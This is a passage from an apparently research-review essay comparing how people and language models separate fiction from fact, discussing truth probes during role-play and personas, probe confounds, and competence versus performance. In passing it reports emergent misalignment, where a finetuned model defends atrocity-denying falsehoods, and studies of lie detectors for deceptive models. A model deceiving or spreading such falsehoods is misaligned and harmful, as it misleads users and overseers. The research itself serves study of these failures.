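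It is also uncertain whether fiction is worse than other texts in this respect. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh point out in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* that readers absorbed in a story may be less likely to use what they know to notice errors. But a story also draws attention to how its events fit together, so readers may be less likely to remember a stray remark about an ocean.

Merely labelling a story as fiction may have little effect on how people read it. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, gave 1,742 people online a short story labelled as based on either true or fictional events, and found no difference in reading behaviour. Earlier studies that did find differences had mostly compared "newspaper" texts with "literature", a stronger contrast. The experiment suggests that experimenters shouldn't assume a label has made readers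 more critical, though it doesn't show that the two groups came away with the same beliefs.

### Conditions for a fair comparison with models

These results look similar to those for models trained on labelled documents. In both cases, general warnings have little effect, and false claims reappear when someone asks a factual question. But the experiments differ so much that we can't yet say whether people or models are better at keeping fiction apart from fact.

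| | Experiments on readers and viewers | Experiments on models |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Usually a plausible error, made in passing | Anything from a subtle technical error to a false law of gravity, often the main subject of the text |
| Exposure | A sentence in a story or a moment in a film, sometimes repeated | A sentence in a prompt, or thousands of documents during finetuning |
| Delay | Minutes to two weeks, with the story out of sight | Often none, with the text still in view, or a test after finetuning, when it is gone |
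| Warning | General, or specific enough to supply the truth | A disclaimer in each document, sometimes identifying the false parts |

People and models should be compared on facts they know equally well, and asking both the same questions doesn't ensure this. Many undergraduates don't know the capital of Kentucky, but a current model almost certainly does. As in Fazio and colleagues' first test, experimenters can question people and models in advance. They can use the same questions for both, record confidence, and then compare errors about facts that each of them knew. They should then use the misleading, accurate and neutral versions of each story for both.

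Exposure is much harder to match between people and models. Slocum and colleagues' models usually needed thousands of documents to adopt a claim, while one story can affect a person's answers. But a person who read several thousand news reports about the same invented event, with no contradicting source, would probably believe in it too, and might be justified, so the difference doesn't show that people are thousands of times more suggestible. A closer comparison would be to finetune a model on many stories, only one of which contains the error.

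A model with a story in its context can use the text while answering questions, like a person taking an open-book test. Experimenters could match this by letting human readers look back at the story. A model finetuned on the story doesn't have the text in its context, but a two-week delay before testing would not affect it, because its weights stay the same while it is idle. People forget and read other things during a delay, so the nearest equivalent for a model would be further training on unrelated text. Repeated testing also affects people and models differently. Marsh and colleagues found that a story's effects after a week were strongest for questions that people had already answered once. Experimenters can avoid this with a model by starting each test from a fresh copy, but with people they need a separate group for each delay.

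Disclaimers that identified the false parts mostly failed with Slocum and colleagues' models, whereas specific warnings worked well for Butler's students. But the students were also told what really happened, and their warning came before a single film clip, while the models' disclaimers appeared in each of thousands of documents. A fair test would give both groups the same warnings, both with and without the correct fact.

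People and models could have equal error rates under all these conditions and still make the mistake for different reasons. A person may answer "the Atlantic" because she has forgotten where she read it, and a finetuned model because it was trained to predict that sentence. Similarly, the preference people and models share for believable conclusions in logic problems doesn't show that it has the same cause in both. Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. For example, if people made more errors after a delay but models didn't make more after further training, forgetting the source would be a poor explanation of the models' errors.

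## What internal measurements show about truth inside a role or a story

Researchers can record a language model's activations as it processes a sentence. These recordings can help them tell whether the model treats a claim in a story as a fact or as something a character said, which psychologists can't observe directly in a human reader. Suppose a model plays a spiritual teacher and praises the power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions. Researchers can use a truth probe to check whether its activations for that claim resemble those for ordinary truths or ordinary falsehoods.

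Two studies from 2026 used probes in this way and seem to contradict each other. One found that the probe's reading reversed during role-play, while the other found that it barely moved. The studies used different methods to build and read their probes, so the details of those methods matter when comparing their results.

### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements known to be true or false, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and the same sentence with "Germany". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. Then they look for a direction in those activations that separates the true statements from the false ones.

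Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but the method also works with two. Suppose the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1). The difference between these averages, (2, 0), is the direction from false to true. A new statement with activations (2.8, 5) scores 2.8 × 2 + 5 × 0 = 5.6. The point halfway between the averages, (2, 1), scores 4. The statement scores higher than that, so the probe classifies it as true. The probe ignores the second number, which might encode the topic or the length of the sentence.

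Many researchers use logistic regression instead. It finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w·x + b high for true statements and low for false ones, where x stands for the activations.

A classifier can find a pattern where there is none, so *Probing the Geometry of Truth* includes a control. The researchers trained four kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B with its trained weights and again with random weights. They measured how often a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. All four probes reached 1.0 with the trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights, so they had detected something the model learned in training.

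Probes trained to tell true statements from false ones can pick up something other than truth. When researchers trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes failed on all six topics with the older Llama-2-7B but beat chance on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a probe's score measures distance from a dividing line, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is very sure of a claim. The paper adds that a probe with a single true–false axis cannot represent statements that are neither true nor false, and may score them as confidently true or false. Many sentences in novels are of this kind.

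### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested what happens to a probe when the conversation changes. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

They trained their probe on yes-or-no questions with the answers filled in. For "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", they recorded the model's activations once as it processed the answer "No" and once as it processed "Yes". The probe learned to give the factual answer a higher score. They then summarised its performance on a set of questions with a *margin score*:

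margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer).

If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question about sound adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3. A negative margin therefore means the probe now tends to favour the non-factual answers.

A short prompt produced a negative margin. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two example replies followed, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The separation between factual and non-factual answers weakened after the announcement and reversed after the examples. Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and Qwen3 14B showed similar reversals.

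In the probe's training data, the factual answer was always also the answer an assistant should give, so the probe could have learned to detect either. On opposite day the two answers differed, and the probe followed the expected one. Its result therefore does not show that Gemma now took the Earth to be larger than the Sun.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on ordinary questions and their opposite-day versions, labelling the factual answer as factual in both. A probe that tracked the expected answer would get the opposite-day half wrong, so training pushed the new probe towards a signal that stays the same when the instruction changes.

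### Chakras, consciousness and a city in the Sun

The researchers used this more robust probe on two longer conversations. In one, taken from earlier published work, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as though it had, then asked general questions and questions about the topic.

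The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions, but became negative for questions about the topic. The table shows how accurately Gemma answered.

| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
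| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Gemma got every chakra question wrong but still got basic science questions right. Its answers about its own identity became less accurate in the conversation where it had claimed to be a god, which also suggests that the change depends on the content of the role. The results for consciousness are harder to judge because the researchers counted denial as the factual answer to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and philosophers dispute whether that answer is correct. The researchers included the chakra conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

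The stability on general questions may be due in part to the method, because the researchers chose a layer partly for how well the probe handled general questions in these same conversations. However, the pattern was similar at other layers from about a third of the way through the model onwards.

Nobody told Gemma that the role-play was over, and the chakra questions could reasonably count as part of it, so these results do not show that the premise leaked out of the role-play. Gemma answered the general questions at the same point in the conversation almost as well as before, so the premise did not spread far beyond its subject.

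Further tests suggest that the probe's scores tracked a role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. The scores swung back and forth as the turns alternated, whereas a lasting change of belief would not reverse with every message. The researchers also repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, and the scores changed in a similar way.

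One version of the chakra conversation added an exchange that came closest to an exit signal. The user said that the model had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its responses, and the scripted reply was critical of them. The margin on chakra questions then recovered substantially but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A probe's margin can therefore shrink with almost no change in the model's answers.

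Stories had much less effect than role-play. In two conversations, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one. After a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the probe's scores on related questions hardly changed. After a story about a language model with Gemma's name that becomes conscious, they changed somewhat more, but still far less than after role-play. Lampinen and colleagues think stories have less effect because the pretence is more explicit.

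The two texts about consciousness make the fairest comparison because they share a subject. But they differ in wording, length and the questions that followed, and two stories are a small sample. The result is encouraging for the novelist with the long-lived Venetian republic, who has said from the start that she is writing fiction, but it would be less so for someone who slips into a role-play without saying so.

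The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker changes. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little reliable change on the topic questions, perhaps because it extracted less information from the conversation.

### Playing Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Victorian spiritualist. People in the past sincerely believed things we now know to be false, so the researchers could vary both whether a claim is true and whether the persona would accept it.

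| Category | True today? | Would the persona accept it? | Example for Darwin or his time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era belief | No | Yes | A luminiferous aether transmits light waves. |
| Era falsehood | No | No | A made-up event from before 1882 |
| Era truth | Yes | Yes | Species change through natural selection. |
| Rejected truth | Yes | No | Germ theory, for someone who lived before the 1850s |

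For each persona, they generated 120 statements per category. They also used true and false claims about the modern world, which the persona could not have known about, and absurd falsehoods and simple timeless truths. The most important comparison is between era beliefs and era falsehoods, because both are false today and cover similar topics.

The researchers created the personas in four ways. The two lightest were a detailed prompt and a set of up to 32 biographical questions and answers. *Persona finetuning* trained the model on 300 answers written in character. *Character training* was more thorough. It started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions in that voice.

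They compared these personas with *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on bad examples from one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A Llama model finetuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended test questions.

Finetuning can shift all of a probe's scores, so the researchers put every model on a common scale. They trained a new probe for each finetuned model, then set the average false statement to 0 and the average true statement to 1:

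calibrated score = (score − average for false) ÷ (average for true − average for false).

*Calibrated lift* is the change in this score for a set of false claims. Suppose false statements average −4 and true ones 6 in the original model, and a claim about the aether scores −1. Its calibrated score is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.30. If the averages after finetuning are −5 and 5 and the claim scores −1.5, its calibrated score is 0.35, so the lift is 0.05. A lift of 1 would move a typical false statement to the average for true ones.

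Sturgeon and colleagues also adapted the belief-depth tests of Slocum and colleagues. In one test, they presented a claim as the model's own statement and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the main results for Llama.

| Training | Movement on the calibrated scale | Defended the false claim | Reasoned from it |
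|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The clearest result comes from persona finetuning and doesn't depend on a probe. The model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, yet usually gave up the character's false beliefs after a single mild challenge, often without leaving the role. It defended era truths 64.9% of the time under the same challenge. The historical Darwin would have had no reason to treat the two groups so differently, so the model's own knowledge evidently still influenced which claims it defended.

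The figures in the other two rows are less comparable than they look in the table. Sturgeon and colleagues describe +0.124 first as a lift and later as a gap, meaning the change for era beliefs minus the change for era falsehoods. A gap can grow because era falsehoods fall, even if era beliefs don't rise.

The number also comes from layer 30. A probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on text in chat format at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, but at layer 56 it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time. The gap for character training at layer 56 was +0.201, which is probably the better figure and is closer to the result for emergent misalignment.

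For emergent misalignment, the +0.28 covers only falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them. The 56% and 82% cover all 13 categories the researchers tested, including ordinary facts. The misaligned model defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, although probe scores for neutral claims barely changed. It therefore defended many more falsehoods than those that had moved towards "true" on the probe.

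Unlike the lighter methods, character training on Llama lowered the probe's scores for truths that the persona's era rejected. The trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This looks more like taking on a worldview than playing a part. The changes in the probe's scores were weaker on Qwen 3 8B.

### Protected beliefs that hardly rise

The same paper reports that every way of creating a persona "selectively protects" era beliefs. This sounds as if the model had started to accept those beliefs, which would contradict a lift of only 0.05.

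Era beliefs were protected only relative to other statements. Putting the model into a persona lowered the probe's scores for nearly everything, true or false, but lowered them least for era beliefs. After persona finetuning, the average score at layer 30 fell by 0.07 for era beliefs and by 1.67 for era falsehoods, so the gap between them grew by 1.60. Simple timeless truths fell by 2.55, but this is not good evidence that Darwin's persona had stopped believing them. The prompt and chat format shift the probe's scores as a whole, so the researchers compare categories instead of interpreting single scores.

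At layer 56, where the probe is more reliable, the gap after persona finetuning was +0.93 in the probe's raw units, which are not fractions of the distance from false to true. On the calibrated scale, with a probe trained on the finetuned model, the gap was close to zero.

Part of the protection also depends little on the particular persona. The gap at layer 30 was +0.88 when the researchers gave Llama biographical facts about the right person, +0.67 with facts drawn at random from the other personas, and +0.33 with general facts in the style of Wikipedia. Llama seems to have become a little more receptive to old-fashioned claims whenever the context described people from the past.

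### Why one probe reversed and the other hardly moved

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could matter.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| What came before the test | A conversation in which the model's turns made claims about the topic | A persona prompt, biographical facts or finetuning |
| Probe's training data | Answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without opposite day | Plain true and false statements |
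| Where the tested claim sat | In the model's turn, as "Yes" or "No" | In the user's turn, as a full statement |
| Measure | Whether factual answers outscore non-factual ones | How far false claims move towards typical truths |

Model size is an unlikely explanation, because larger Gemma models changed more than smaller ones, and by that pattern the 70-billion-parameter Llama should have changed the most. But the two families were trained differently, and neither study ran its role-play experiments on the other's model.

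The position of the claim looks like a more promising explanation. A "Yes" in the model's turn is the character's own statement, so the model has to keep track of whether it fits the character, whereas a statement in the user's turn comes from someone else. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) objects that earlier work on whether role-playing models "believe" their words leaves it unclear whether the model would make these statements itself. However, Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they put the statements in the model's turn, though the appendix they cite for this gives no figures. If they are right, position alone can't explain the difference.

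The model's own earlier statements may matter more. By the end of the chakra conversation, the context contained many of the model's own claims about chakras, whereas Llama's persona prompt named Darwin and described the limits of his knowledge but did not have him assert that the aether exists. The science-fiction stories also put false claims in the model's turn, but as part of a story, and Gemma's scores barely moved. These results suggest that a probe reverses when the model has asserted the claims in its own voice, though no experiment has tested this directly.

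The probes may also have learned different things. Training on opposite day keeps a probe from confusing truth with the expected answer when every answer is reversed. In the chakra conversation only some answers are reversed, which the probe had never seen. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that probes for truth, deception and lies often fail on personas that contradict the facts, and that they respond to concepts that only correlate with truth.

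A better comparison would run one model through the chakra conversation, then apply both probes to the same claims, once in the user's turn and once in the model's. It should also include a version in which the model plays the teacher but hasn't yet mentioned chakras.

### Relevant and irrelevant context

Tests on older models had already shown that context affects truth probes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 and OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters. One set of items came from school science. For example, the model read that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter, then read a proposed answer to when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The researchers compared the probability that the probe assigned to the answer being correct with and without these premises.

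On average, the premises shifted the probes' estimates in the right direction. One logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B gave an average probability of 0.50 that the answer was true without premises, 0.78 when the premises supported it and 0.24 when they contradicted it. The researchers had trained this probe without any premises, so the model's internal representation of the answer must already have reflected the context.

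But an unrelated premise changed the probe's probability about 90% as much as the real one did, and a string of random characters changed it about as much as the real one. When the researchers trained the probe on items with premises, these effects dropped to between 50% and 60% of the real premise's effect. A shift in a probe's score after a long story may therefore have nothing to do with the story's content. Lampinen and colleagues' general questions guard against this, because an effect from the amount of text alone should have changed the results on those questions too.

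Schouten and colleagues also tested whether a model accepts a premise as stated or evaluates it against its stored knowledge. In OLMo's later layers, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. They suggest that instruction tuning makes models more likely to represent earlier assertions as true even when they conflict with that knowledge. This would help a model answer questions within a story or role, but could lead to wrong answers after the story or role has ended.

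The familiarity of a fiction may also matter. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models with two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used newly invented names, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates. The researchers treated statements of one kind as true and measured how many true statements a model then stopped accepting.

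In the behavioural test, the researchers put 100 such statements before a question about whether a real statement was correct. After the fictional list, the median model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities. After lists of invented places, it stopped accepting 51% or 53%, depending on how the researchers had made up the names. For word definitions, the figures were 34% after fiction and 49% or 67% after inventions.

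These effects are large, but they consist of models no longer affirming some real facts. Fiction didn't leak into the factual answers, since Bikini Bottom never appeared in one. The prompt, as the paper prints it, doesn't explain what the list is for, and "neither true nor false" was one of the possible replies. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model might reasonably treat the next one as possibly fictional too.

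The internal test produced much smaller changes, below 2% for cities, 4% for medical statements and 8% for definitions. For this test, the researchers relabelled fictional statements as true in the probe's training data and retrained the probe, without giving the model any fiction to read. The low figures show that real truths remain easy to separate out even when statements about Bikini Bottom are labelled true. They do not measure how the models' activations change after the list, so they cannot establish that the models kept their knowledge inside and only talked differently.

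Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning on false documents affected unfamiliar invented names much more than famous ones such as Hogwarts, which is consistent with the advantage of familiar fiction.

### What else a probe could be tracking

The main objection to all these results is that "truth" is only the researchers' label for a direction that separates their examples. A true sentence is often also more likely to appear in text, a better fit with the sentences around it, and what an assistant should say. A probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and still score perfectly on simple facts.

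Schouten and colleagues describe two earlier criticisms. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that probes might detect how widely people hold a belief, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that methods without labelled examples can miss the truth when another feature is more prominent. Either problem would matter for fiction. For example, a probe that measures how common a claim is might give "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" a high score, whether or not the model represents Holmes as fictional.

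Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probe may track likelihood or coherence, and their own figures give some support to this concern. Before any persona finetuning, era beliefs already scored about 0.38 on the calibrated scale, where the average false statement scores 0. Era falsehoods scored about the same, so the fact that people once believed the claims can't explain the high starting score. The probe may be responding to how plausible or unusual these sentences are compared with the simple ones it was trained on.

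A separate classifier provides better evidence that the truth probe doesn't merely detect what the persona would say. This classifier could tell era beliefs from era falsehoods with 95.2% accuracy, so the activations contain information about what the persona would endorse. But its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

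Schouten and colleagues mention similar evidence from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which a model read short stories where a character could be wrong about something. Simple probes could recover both what was true in the story and what the character believed. Models can apparently represent someone's false belief alongside the fact it contradicts, which is one requirement for keeping a frame.

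Another serious explanation for the reversals in Gemma is still that the probe tracks the expected answer rather than the correct one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that training a probe only on honest contexts can't show whether it detects the correct answer or the model's output, because the two are the same there. The paper recommends including deceptive contexts in the training data, and warns that a score below chance doesn't by itself show that the model has lost the truth. A probe that is wrong every time still separates the two answers perfectly, so someone who knew about opposite day could reverse its readings.

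Gemma answered every chakra question falsely, so the character's answer was always the false one. A negative margin could therefore mean that Gemma still distinguished true from false, or only that it distinguished answers that suit the teacher from answers that don't.

Researchers who want to catch models lying often give a model a fictional scenario that encourages deception. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is consciously playing a role, knowingly writing fiction or believing that the situation is real.

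### Causal tests

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's output changes. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes two such tests for a model that answers "Yes" or "No" to factual statements. Adding the direction to the activations for a false statement should change the answer from "No" to "Yes", and removing it from those for a true statement should change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

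Such tests have worked for simple facts. Schouten and colleagues report that Marks and Tegmark moved the activations for false statements along a truth direction, which made the model more likely to call those statements true. The most effective direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

Schouten and colleagues then used the method to move a premise's activations in Llama-2-13B towards "false", and measured how the probe scored a conclusion that followed from the premise. The conclusion's probability fell by at most about ten percentage points, while the probability of conclusions that the premise contradicted rose. So the direction seems to carry some of a premise's effect, though perhaps a modest part. However, they scored the conclusion with the same direction rather than by the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a user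 would have noticed a difference.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) studies something closer to what happens after a false story. It proposes that models learn to represent truth because true sentences tend to appear with other true sentences, and false ones with other false ones. After a few false sentences, a model would then predict more of them, and its representation of truth would make the correct answer less likely. When the researchers intervened on that representation in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false sentences. This mechanism could partly explain what happened in the chakra conversation. It can't fully explain it, because a general tendency to predict falsehoods would also have damaged Gemma's answers about basic science.

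Nobody has shown that the reversals during role-play cause the false answers. Lampinen and colleagues read their probe after the answer was in place, which they say leaves no straightforward way to check its causal role. In a related experiment, they pushed the activations just before the answer in one direction. In an empty context, this made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. On the questions about consciousness, the push had a similar effect before and after the conversation.

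## Missing ability or unused ability

Gemma 3 27B answered most of the chakra questions correctly without the role-play, but got every one wrong after it. The conversation didn't change the model's weights, so the information needed to answer correctly was still there, but the role-play kept the model from using it.

Most failures are harder to diagnose. Suppose a user asks a model to imagine that Paris is in Italy, and the model still says the Eiffel Tower is in France. The model may be unable to keep to such a premise, or it may have the ability but not use it on this question. A better prompt or more time to reason may bring out an unused ability, but probably won't supply a missing one.

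### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists call what a system knows or can do its *competence*, and what it does on a given occasion its *performance*. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should keep the two apart, as developmental psychologists do. For example, babies stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they know unsupported objects fall, and that when they drop a favourite toy, the cause is poor control of their hands rather than ignorance.

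A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts aren't suited to English sounds. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but not the grammar, and his vocal tract couldn't explain that failure.

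Firestone suggests giving machines human limitations, giving people a machine's limitations, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment, people looked at patterns of visual noise that an image classifier had labelled with high confidence as everyday objects. When they had to choose from a few of the classifier's own labels, they chose its label for the image more often than chance would predict. A similar test could be used for the question about cacti in a world where rain makes deserts expand. People compared with GPT-5 should have to answer yes or no, as it did, without the option of saying that it depends on the desert.

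Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily doubt that a good score shows real ability but seldom doubt that a bad score shows its absence. They call the second habit *auxiliary oversight*, because it overlooks obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. They also warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is dismissing a method because people don't use it. A model that kept fiction apart from fact by tracking style and wording would still count as competent if its method worked on new stories.

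In one letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver has to say what MNO becomes (MNQ). Models did well on such puzzles but worse when researchers introduced a counterfactual premise by scrambling the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in a list, which models do badly without a tool. If Webb and colleagues are right, the models could have accepted the new alphabet and still failed.

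Millière and Rathkopf list another obstacle that looks a lot like override. A small network that has learned a general method for a kind of arithmetic can still give wrong answers because memorised ones interfere. They count this as a performance failure. It's doubtful that the same reasoning applies to false premises, because an obstacle is only auxiliary if it is separate from the ability in question, and setting aside "Paris is in France" is a large part of keeping the premise. A model that can do everything except suppress the stored fact has some of the ability, but not the part being tested.

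People also sometimes mistake fiction for fact, as did the readers who called the Atlantic the largest ocean after reading a short story. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence.

### How much the test itself demands

*Task demands* are the parts of a test that make it harder without measuring the ability being studied. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a demand for reading, whereas using larger numbers only makes the arithmetic harder.

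Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities. They used 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none finetuned as assistants. To test word prediction, for example, they either asked a model which word was most likely to come next or read off the probability it gave to the right word. For number puzzles, they either had the model write the answer or checked whether it gave the right option a higher probability than the others.

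Models generally scored lower on the more demanding version, and the gap was larger for smaller models. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for number puzzles, word prediction and grammar, but not for a set of trick questions, and the Pythia models mostly didn't show it. When Hu and Frank tested one model at ten points during its training, its abilities also showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

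Many of the experiments on false premises used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Requiring a model to answer in a fixed format or explain its answer could make it look worse at keeping a premise than it is, and this would affect small models most. However, these were base models from 2023 and 2024, and finetuned assistants may handle instructions better.

A less demanding test doesn't prevent every intuitive mistake. In one of the trick questions, a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answers even when Hu and Frank only compared the probabilities of the answers. As with the models that solved the familiar trolley problem instead of the altered one, a tempting answer was readily available.

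### Evidence for an unused ability

Rewording the question is the easiest check. If a failure disappears under another wording, the model presumably had the ability all along. GPT-4o's refusals to answer the trolley problem disappeared when the prompt described the tracks. But a new wording can also supply something the model lacked. The 16 worked examples that raised GPT-4's score in base 9 may have taught it the method rather than revealed that it knew it, and a rewritten premise may happen to contain a word that suggests the right answer. The claim that the wording caused a failure can be just as hard to disprove, because when no rewording helps, someone can always say that researchers haven't found the right one yet. Anyone who blames the wording should therefore say beforehand which feature of it caused the failure.

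Another check is to ask the model to state the frame, as comprehension checks do for a changed rule. A model that can say which statements belong to the novel has evidently registered the premise. Sceptics can reply that stating a rule and applying it are different abilities, since a student can recite a grammar rule and still break it. The question may also remind the model of something it had stopped taking into account. A correct reply therefore rules out that the model missed the premise, but the model may still be unable to use it.

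Internal measurements could avoid both problems if a probe can read the frame and a causal test shows that the model uses it. Even then, changing the activations may have affected something other than the frame, such as the model's tendency to say "yes". And if a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form that this kind of probe can't read.

More reasoning sometimes corrects a wrong answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation before it writes a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needs larger jars for glow sticks because something was too big. After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". They conclude that the model had the competence but lacked the computing time. One could object that the extra steps created the solution instead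 of uncovering it. This is partly a dispute about words, and a user whose chatbot answers without reasoning gets the wrong answer either way. A lack of improvement doesn't prove that an ability is missing, either. Reasoning rarely led models to reject the claims that Slocum and colleagues had taught them by finetuning, probably because the training had changed the knowledge the models were reasoning from.

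### Questions about things that don't exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied what models do with invented concepts. One model made up a concept in a college subject, wrote a multiple-choice question about it as if it were real, and marked one of the four options as correct. For example, one question was about which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the "Zorban faith". A model then answered each question in a new session, with the options shuffled. In another version, the first model wrote a textbook paragraph about the concept and based the question on it, but the answering model didn't see the paragraph.

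Zhou and colleagues collected 8,840 questions and used 13 GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama models, all of which have since been replaced by the companies that made them. Random guessing would match the marked answer 25% of the time. The models matched it 54% of the time on questions written directly and 86% on questions based on a paragraph. These figures exclude refusals, so a model that answered 44 of 100 questions and matched the marked answer on 24 would score 55%.

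Since there is no Zorban faith, a match only means that the models make things up in similar ways. Zhou and colleagues tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. When a question came from a paragraph, the marked answer was often the longest option, but always choosing the longest would have scored below 86%. Untuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well as the assistant versions, while most older models did little better than chance. The researchers therefore suspect that the similarity comes from the original training text.

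They then checked whether the models recognised the concepts as invented. In one test, they added a fifth option saying that the question had no answer because the concept did not exist. In another, they showed a model the textbook paragraph and asked whether it described a real concept. On average, models identified the paragraphs as fictional much more often than they chose the fifth option for questions based on them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can recognise some fiction when asked but often don't use this ability when answering questions.

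These results are weaker evidence of an unused ability than they appear, because the two tests gave the models different material. A paragraph explaining a concept at length gives more signs that it is invented than a question and its options do. A model could therefore recognise the paragraph as fiction but mistake the question for obscure physics. The direct test also used only invented concepts, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. A fairer test would ask "Is this concept real?" about the question itself and include real concepts that few people have heard of.

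The models also had a reason to choose an option regardless of what they had recognised. In the main experiment, the prompt told them to reply with only the letter of an option. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue more generally that training and testing reward models for guessing when they are uncertain. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a random guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average. A model trained to do well on such tests might choose a celestial event even if it doubted that the Zorban faith existed.

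### Two scientists and a car wash

Nobody could know the right answers to the questions in *Shared Imagination*. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used questions that have right answers to test whether models get them wrong because they lack the facts or because they don't apply them.

Most of their test consists of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that roughly fits both, adds a decisive fact that rules one of them out, and asks which scientist it describes. In the paper's example, the physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, so the answer is Fermi rather than Einstein. The models also answered two separate questions, one about each scientist, that show whether they knew the decisive fact.

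| Model | Errors with little reasoning | Errors with more reasoning | Errors despite knowing both facts, little reasoning | Errors despite knowing both facts, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.90% | 6.22% | 60.66% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.23% | 10.56% | 55.10% | 45.31% |
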